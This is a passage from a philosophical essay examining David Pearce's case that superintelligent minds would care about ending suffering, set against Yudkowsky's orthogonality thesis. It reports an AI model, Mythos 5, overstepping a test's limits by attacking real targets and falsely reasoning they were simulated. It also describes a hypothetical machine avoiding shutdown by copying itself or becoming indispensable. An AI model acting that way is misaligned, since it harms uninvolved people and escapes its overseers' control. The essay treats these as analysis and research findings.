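The research on mirror-touch gives this only limited support. Pearce linked to work by Michael Banissy and Jamie Ward, who reported in 2007 that people with the condition scored higher than others on only one part of an empathy questionnaire, emotional reactivity. Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues tested a larger group in 2016 and found no heightened empathy. They also found that the condition can occur with autism. Pearce could reasonably reply that feeling a touch on the cheek is very different from sharing someone's agony, but that also means nobody has observed the ability his argument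 depends on.

Even a mind that felt others' pain as its own might not be motivated to help them. A person who feels pain when they see a stranger cut can stop it by helping the stranger or by looking away. A superintelligence that felt our pain by simulating us could likewise end its own pain by ending the simulation. Pearce could reply that it would then no longer fully know what we were feeling. But he needs to show that feeling our pain would motivate it to help us, and the pain could motivate it to know less instead.

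### Walling off the feeling

A commenter called Kawoomba, writing as a mock inquisitor, argued that a paperclipper would feel pain. If it modelled a suffering person in enough detail, the model would itself be a suffering person, so part of the machine would be in pain. Yudkowsky thought this quite likely, since the machine would have no reason to avoid creating such models. But he pointed out that a machine might also predict pain without reproducing it. Similarly, the number sequences called Goodstein sequences can go on for an astronomically long time but always end at zero, so a program that prints "0" gives the right final answer without computing any of the steps.

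Even if the model does suffer, the machine won't act differently unless something connects that suffering to its behavior. One commenter said that a paperclipper that knew causing suffering was wrong would no more change course than a thrown rock with those words painted on it. Shminux said he would design a paperclip maximizer with the parts that modelled people separate from the part that held the goal. He thought psychopaths and narcissists already do something like this.

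According to shminux, Pearce could reply either that no such barrier would be secure enough or that a feeling behind a barrier is not a real first-person experience. He guessed that Pearce meant the second, and he accepted that point. But he argued that a good designer would then build a machine without the first-person experience.

Pearce would call that machine ignorant, and he may be right. Its ignorance matters to the strong form of the orthogonality thesis only if it makes the machine worse at something. The machine couldn't study consciousness from the inside, but GloriaSidorum asked why it would be any worse at making paperclips. To predict people, it would only need to know that they try to avoid certain experiences. Whowhowho replied that knowing why they avoid them would help in unfamiliar situations. That seems true, but a detailed enough account of the brain might also explain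 why.

### Learning without limit

Whowhowho gave another argument that a paperclipper would eventually lose its goal. To make as many paperclips as possible, it has to keep learning. It can't know in advance which knowledge will be useful, so it will have to investigate experience at some point, and what it learns might change its values. He gave the example of someone who studies theology to defend Christianity better and ends up convinced that there are no good arguments for it.

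Another commenter asked whether Gandhi would read the *Necronomicon*, a fictional book of dark magic, if it might give him more power to help people but would probably turn him evil. A paperclipper could likewise refuse to learn things that might change its goal. Whowhowho objected that Gandhi knows what the book does, while the machine can't tell which discoveries are dangerous. Someone else then suggested that the machine could first work out how to build a successor whose goal would survive any discovery.

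Nobody has shown that this is possible, so whowhowho's worry is fair. But his theologian gave up Christianity because he found that the arguments for it were bad. A machine that simply wants paperclips doesn't hold a belief about them that evidence could overturn. New facts would change its view of how to make them, but something else would have to change the goal itself.

A goal that drifts also need not drift towards compassion. Armstrong asks why anyone who doubts that designers can give an AI the goal they want should expect all AIs to end up with the same goal, instead of scattering more widely. A commenter on his paper answered that a mind may need to be good at philosophy to improve itself beyond a certain point, and that good philosophers may dislike anything arbitrary. The best possible philosopher might then decide that every goal is arbitrary except seeking pleasure and avoiding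 pain.

This would give Pearce what he needs, and the commenter thought it more likely than Armstrong did. Another commenter replied that a paperclipper can make more paperclips by avoiding arbitrary beliefs, but not by avoiding an arbitrary goal. Armstrong asked why philosophical ability should lead to one particular goal when nobody would expect this of mathematical ability. The first commenter answered that, among the minds we know, those that can improve their own methods of reasoning also tend to question their goals. But these minds are nearly all human, and humans don't start out with a single clear goal to protect.

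### People and farmed animals

Humans may be a counterexample too. People kill about 1.5 billion pigs a year for meat. Most people who eat pork believe that pigs can suffer, and many know something about the conditions on farms, but they keep eating it.

Pearce doesn't deny that people can understand suffering and not care. He told one commenter that people who became better at taking other perspectives wouldn't necessarily act on them, and he suspected that meat grown without animals would do more than compassion to end factory farming. He also noted that psychiatrists define antisocial personality disorder partly by a disregard for the rights of others. He said that most of us would have the disorder if the definition covered other species, and that all humans might count as near-psychopaths by the standards of a future superintelligence.

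Pearce can say that people eat pigs because they know the pigs' suffering only in a shallow way. The example doesn't refute him, since nobody has the full knowledge he describes. But if he explains every case of knowing and not caring as shallow knowledge, no human case can count against him. His claim is then in danger of being true by definition, unless we can measure how deep a person's knowledge is without looking at how they behave.

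### Two questions about pain

Rob, the commenter who had proposed a milder reading of Pearce's realism, thought the disagreement depended on two questions about minds. One is whether someone can feel pain without being motivated by it. If anguish always includes wanting it to stop, then a machine that felt anguish would have at least some motive to stop it. But if pain can occur without that motive, as David Lewis's mad pain suggests, a machine could feel agony and remain indifferent.

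The other question is whether full knowledge of a suffering creature requires feeling what it feels. Rob suggested that a mind might fully represent a cow's pain without feeling it, or might represent one kind of experience using a different kind. If so, a superintelligence could know everything about cows without feeling an urge to help them, even if pain always motivates whoever feels it.

Pearce's argument works only if pain motivates whoever feels it and full knowledge of pain involves feeling it. Rob thought these were questions for philosophy of mind and computer science, and that a theory of ethics would not settle them. He also pointed out that even if Pearce is right about both, the desire to help might exist only in a "tiny powerless portion" of the machine.

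## Which minds the argument covers and what they would do

According to step 5, a full-spectrum superintelligence would work to end suffering. Even if that is true, it matters for the future only if such minds come to exist and have the power to act. Pearce expects them to be our descendants. Pearce thinks the machines that worry Yudkowsky would have no experiences, so his argument doesn't cover them.

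### Heroin and convergence

In 2012 Pearce defended convergence on LessWrong with an analogy. People who have never tried heroin lead all sorts of lives, but those who try it risk ending up with much the same life, because the drug acts on opioid pathways that are much the same in everyone. He suggested that intelligent animals who could rewrite their genes and control their own reward circuits might converge too. He thought they would more likely raise their default mood and live on gradients of intense happiness than all become the equivalent of addicts, partly because natural selection would work against addiction. He thought nobody knew enough to rule this convergence out, though he didn't think it was inevitable.

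The analogy suggests that minds with the same reward system can come to want the same thing, which is consistent with the orthogonality thesis. But heroin users don't come to share a goal by becoming more intelligent, and the drug doesn't make them care about anyone else's pleasure. Even if our descendants all came to pursue their own happiness, step 5 would still need a separate argument.

In 2013 Pearce saw a strong case that rational biological agents with a pain-pleasure axis would phase out suffering wherever they could reach, unless people began to care about a narrower range of beings. A commenter thought this came close to assuming the conclusion, and suspected that agents who favour themselves would gather more resources than impartial ones. Pearce said he still struggled with the idea of a superintelligent paperclipper, but he agreed that if one was feasible and even probable, the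 orthogonality thesis was "most likely true".

This concession settles most of the original dispute. Pearce can still refuse to call a machine superintelligent if it knows nothing of experience, but Yudkowsky could stop using the word and be just as worried about the machine. Pearce can also argue that a machine without experience would lack some ability it needs to overpower us. Whether it would is a factual question about what unconscious machines can do, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the badness of pain is an objective fact.

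His forecast about our descendants also survives, but it depends on timing. In *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, Pearce admits that human self-editing looks too slow to compete with software. He answers that better AI will give people better tools for editing their genes and brains, and that small genetic changes can have large effects, as the difference between humans and chimpanzees shows. His answer works only if the machines remain tools in the meantime. On HedWeb (2026) he says that recent progress in AI left him "completely blindsided", and wonders whether it could help end suffering this century. The same progress makes it more likely that powerful machines will arrive long before full-spectrum minds.

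### Why Pearce thinks computers have no minds

Phenomenal binding is the joining of separately processed features into one experience. Different groups of brain cells handle colour, edges and motion, and no single place in the brain puts the results together, yet someone watching a football match sees several players at once on one pitch. The question of how this happens is called the binding problem. People with simultanagnosia can see only one object at a time, which shows how much the rest of us rely on binding.

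Pearce thinks no digital computer can do this. He explained why to the philosopher Magnus Vinding (2021), in *Conversation with David Pearce about digital sentience and the binding problem*, and Vinding condensed the argument into four steps:

1. Our minds are unified.
2. A mind is identical with something physical, and isn't an extra thing that the physical world somehow produces.
3. A unified mind must therefore be a unified physical state.
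4. Only a quantum coherent state seems to be unified in the right way.

In a coherent state, several possibilities exist together as one state, called a superposition. A digital computer's programs, by contrast, run only if each bit is definitely a 1 or a 0, separate from the others. Pearce imagines giving every bit its own speck of experience. The program would run as before, but nobody would experience the specks together, however fast or complicated the code. He calls such systems digital zombies, which may be highly intelligent but are not subjects of experience.

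The usual objection is that brains are too warm and wet for this. Contact with the surroundings destroys superpositions. Pearce cites the physicist Max Tegmark's argument that in a brain this happens within about a millionth of a billionth of a second, and accepts the figure for the sake of argument. He proposes that a mind is a rapid succession of these brief states, which seems continuous as a film does. He predicts that sensitive enough instruments would find patterns in these states that match the objects we perceive, where most researchers would expect noise. Nobody has done such an experiment. In 2025 Pearce wrote on HedWeb that he had tried to design one using "mini-brains", small clumps of lab-grown brain tissue, but found the technicalities too daunting.

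Step 4 is the weakest part of the argument. When Vinding asked why a synchronized electromagnetic field wouldn't be unified enough, Pearce said he had no idea how to derive a unified mind from anything classical. His answer is a reason to look for something better than the classical accounts, but little evidence for his own. Vinding points out that someone could accept the first three steps, stay open about the fourth, and still doubt that today's computers are conscious.

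The main opposing view is that the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever carries it out. If a computer could reproduce everything a brain does, and the mind is nothing over and above the brain, then insisting that consciousness requires carbon looks like prejudice. The philosopher David Chalmers strengthened this case in 1995 by imagining someone whose neurons are replaced, one at a time, with chips that do the same job. The person would go on talking about vivid colours throughout. If their experience of the colours were fading, they would be badly mistaken about it while reasoning perfectly well about everything else, which Chalmers found hard to believe.

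People who hold this view can reject step 3 by saying that a mind is unified when what it sees, hears and remembers can all influence what it does next, and that this doesn't require a single physical state. Vinding replies that lighthouses hundreds of kilometres apart could then form one mind by exchanging signals, and he doubts that most people would accept this. Our intuition that this is absurd may be unreliable, because nobody has any experience of a network of lighthouses large enough to copy a brain.

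If Pearce is wrong about computers, his argument could also cover some machines, but not all of them, because Yudkowsky's paperclipper doesn't need pleasure or pain, whatever it is built from. Pearce also told Vinding that even if quantum computers turned out to be conscious, he would no more expect them to have a pleasure-pain axis than to know the taste of garlic. Such a machine might have a rich inner life but no first-hand knowledge of agony. So the argument applies only to conscious minds that can feel good or bad. Pearce's best guess is that these will be animals, their edited descendants, and some networks that people grow from living neurons.

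### Whether an unconscious machine could be dangerous

Pearce wrote an essay called "Autistic AI" in answer to Yudkowsky's paperclipper, and in 2025 he returned to the subject on HedWeb. He doubted that "ignoramus AI" threatens life, since it knows nothing of conscious experience, though he said he might reconsider after reading Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He asked people who predict doom to argue for epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness has no effects. He thought they needed it because they expect machines without consciousness to outperform humans at everything. Pearce had already argued that epiphenomenalism undermines itself, because if consciousness had no effects, it couldn't cause anyone to write about it.

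That is a good argument against epiphenomenalism, but people who fear AI don't have to be epiphenomenalists. Feathers help a bird fly, yet aeroplanes fly without them. Consciousness may likewise contribute to what a human brain does, while a machine gets the same results in another way. Pearce says on HedWeb that AI can already talk about consciousness more intelligently than almost all sentient beings. If he is right that these models aren't conscious, a system can talk well about consciousness without having it. This doesn't show that consciousness has no effects, because the models learned to talk about it from the writings of conscious people.

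By 2026 Pearce was less sure of the limits of zombie intelligence. He told a correspondent on HedWeb that he was "very cautious" about claiming any upper bound to it, and gave chess as an example. Binding helps most people play better than someone with simultanagnosia, but Stockfish, a chess program he regards as a zombie, beats everyone. He was confident only that classical computers would never become subjects of experience. He still called most AI risks "moonshine", though he thought a few were too nasty to describe in print.

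Pearce thinks the worst danger comes from men who use AI as a weapon against other men. He also argues that people who dislike a computer can switch it off at the mains, however clever it is. To prevent this, he says, the machine would have to watch people everywhere and defeat their plans in real time, and predicting them all is computationally intractable. But human conquerors have never needed to predict everyone, and a machine might copy itself to many computers or make itself so useful that few people want to turn it off.

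Exploring consciousness is supposedly the one thing a zombie can't do, but that limit may be temporary. Pearce suggests on HedWeb that people could attach a sentient module, perhaps grown from brain cells, to an unconscious AI. The AI would have no access to the module's experiences, but the module could investigate consciousness and do anything else a sentient mind can do. A paperclipper could then use the module's findings without feeling what the module felt. This would weaken Pearce's case against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, since the machine would no longer have to give up the study of consciousness to keep its goal.

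### The AISI incident

A recent incident shows how an AI system can describe a harm correctly and still cause it, or at least try to. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards used on Anthropic's generally released models were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations. In the most serious case, it attacked a real software project. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

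The institute's researchers then replayed the situation in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

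A defender of orthogonality could say that the thesis would lead us to expect this. The system's own answers showed that it had the relevant information, but the information didn't control what it did. The comparison with a paperclipper is loose, though, because Mythos 5 isn't a superintelligence with a single fixed goal, and its wrong conclusion that its targets were simulated may have been a factual error. The researchers still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation.

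Pearce could say that the incident is irrelevant to his argument. In his view Mythos 5 is a zombie, so its statement that an attack would harm people reflected no understanding of what harm feels like. He wrote on HedWeb in 2025 that zombie AI can behave more kindly than sentient humans but is also "potentially more diabolical". This defence protects his claim about full-spectrum minds, but it makes his doubts about AI risk harder to maintain. The model's lack of understanding of suffering did not stop it from attacking strangers, and on his view is partly why nothing held it back.

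Pearce's proposed remedy is to build unconscious AIs that reliably detect sentient beings and treat them well, which he thinks engineers could do with a sound theory of consciousness. The benevolence would then come from the engineers, not from the machines' intelligence. Pearce and Yudkowsky agree that someone has to give such machines the right goal.

### Friendly to sentience

Suppose full-spectrum minds arrive first and care about suffering as Pearce expects. He says they would be no more devoted to humans in particular than to Aryans, and he doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would want "omnivorous killer apes" around in their present form. Even if such a mind never wantonly hurt anyone, it might rearrange your matter and energy into what he calls "a blissful smart angel", and it isn't obvious that you would survive.

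The most extreme version is a "utilitronium shockwave", in which a superintelligence would convert everything within its reach, including all existing life, into utilitronium, which Pearce also calls hedonium. He notes that this seems clearly to be unfriendly AI only if we assume that a person persists over time and that losing one matters. Pearce used his doubts about personal identity to argue that Jane should care about the cow, and here the same doubts remove one of our main objections to being replaced.

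Classical utilitarianism, which tells us to maximize happiness minus suffering, seems to require the conversion. If the matter in one person could hold a thousand times as much happiness once converted to hedonium, leaving that person alone would forgo 999 times the happiness in their life. Pearce draws this conclusion on HedWeb, writing that classical utilitarianism is "inconsistent with long-term human survival".

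Pearce is a negative utilitarian, but in the same place he calls classical utilitarianism the most credible way to make value part of the natural world. This complicates step 5. If the pain-pleasure axis is a measure of value built into the world, it measures bliss as well as pain, and a mind that read it correctly might care more about creating bliss than about ending pain. Two minds could both know exactly what agony and bliss are like and still disagree about how to weigh one against the other. Pearce's argument doesn't establish which of them would be mistaken.

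### Ending suffering by ending life

A mind that cared only about ending suffering might be no safer. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that negative utilitarianism seems to require a ruler with a suitable weapon to kill everyone instantly and painlessly. If only suffering counts, a dead planet is better than one with ten billion happy people and a single toothache. Pearce's own plan would also bring suffering to zero, but if it took 300 years, suffering would continue in the meantime, so painless extinction tomorrow would still be better by this measure. Even the paperclipper could end suffering, since paperclips don't suffer. Pearce remarks that on some value systems a universe made entirely of paperclips would count as friendly to sentience, and cites the philosopher David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm.

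Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, described a similar outcome in a 2017 essay on what he called benevolent artificial anti-natalism. He imagined a superintelligence that wants the best for us and understands us better than we do. It sees that our lives contain more suffering than we admit, and that evolution gave us a bias in favour of existing. It also knows that nobody can suffer from not existing, so it concludes we would be better off if we didn't exist. Metzinger offered this as a thought experiment, not a prediction. His machine isn't mistaken about suffering or hostile towards us, so better knowledge of how we feel wouldn't obviously change its mind.

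Pearce rejects omnicide, the killing of everyone, as a way to end suffering. On HedWeb he calls advocating it a dangerous distraction that turns potential supporters into enemies. Evolution "bribes us with pleasure", he says, so billions of people love life and would never agree to end it. Gradients of bliss would remove suffering while letting people keep their projects, and people with very different moral and religious views could accept them. He stresses bliss partly to make clear that he wants paradise and not oblivion.

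These are good reasons for a human campaigner, who needs other people's support, but a superintelligence strong enough to ignore us would not need it. Pearce seems aware of this problem, since he has asked how great the risk is that an AI told to end suffering would end sentient life instead of reprogramming it. He could answer that extinction on Earth would abandon any suffering animals elsewhere in the galaxy. In 2025 he discussed on HedWeb "cosmic rescue missions" to such worlds. But he thinks only digital AI could carry them out, so they wouldn't require anyone on Earth to be alive. He also leans towards thinking that life is very rare.

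Pearce has suggested a compromise between human survival and the hedonium shockwave. A small archipelago of societies on Earth would keep the greatest possible personal freedom and live on gradients of bliss, while AI turned the rest of the accessible universe into hedonium. He says on HedWeb that this is worse than full conversion by strict classical utilitarian standards, but that some people find the idea of coercive bliss upsetting and shouldn't have to worry. A classical utilitarian superintelligence that spared the Earth would give up only a minute share of the possible happiness, but a strict maximizer doesn't give up even a small amount for nothing. So the archipelago would probably last only if people secured it while they still had the power to bargain, or if the superintelligence valued something besides happiness.

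In Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), aliens called the Superhappies want us to live and to stop suffering. He traces them to Pearce. They find other creatures' pain unbearable, and when they meet humans they propose to remove our capacity for pain, embarrassment and heartbreak. They are honest and kind, and offer to take on some human values in exchange, but they would go ahead without our consent. In one ending, humanity accepts the change. In the other, the human crew blow up an inhabited human star system, killing most of the people there, to cut the Superhappies off from the rest of humanity.
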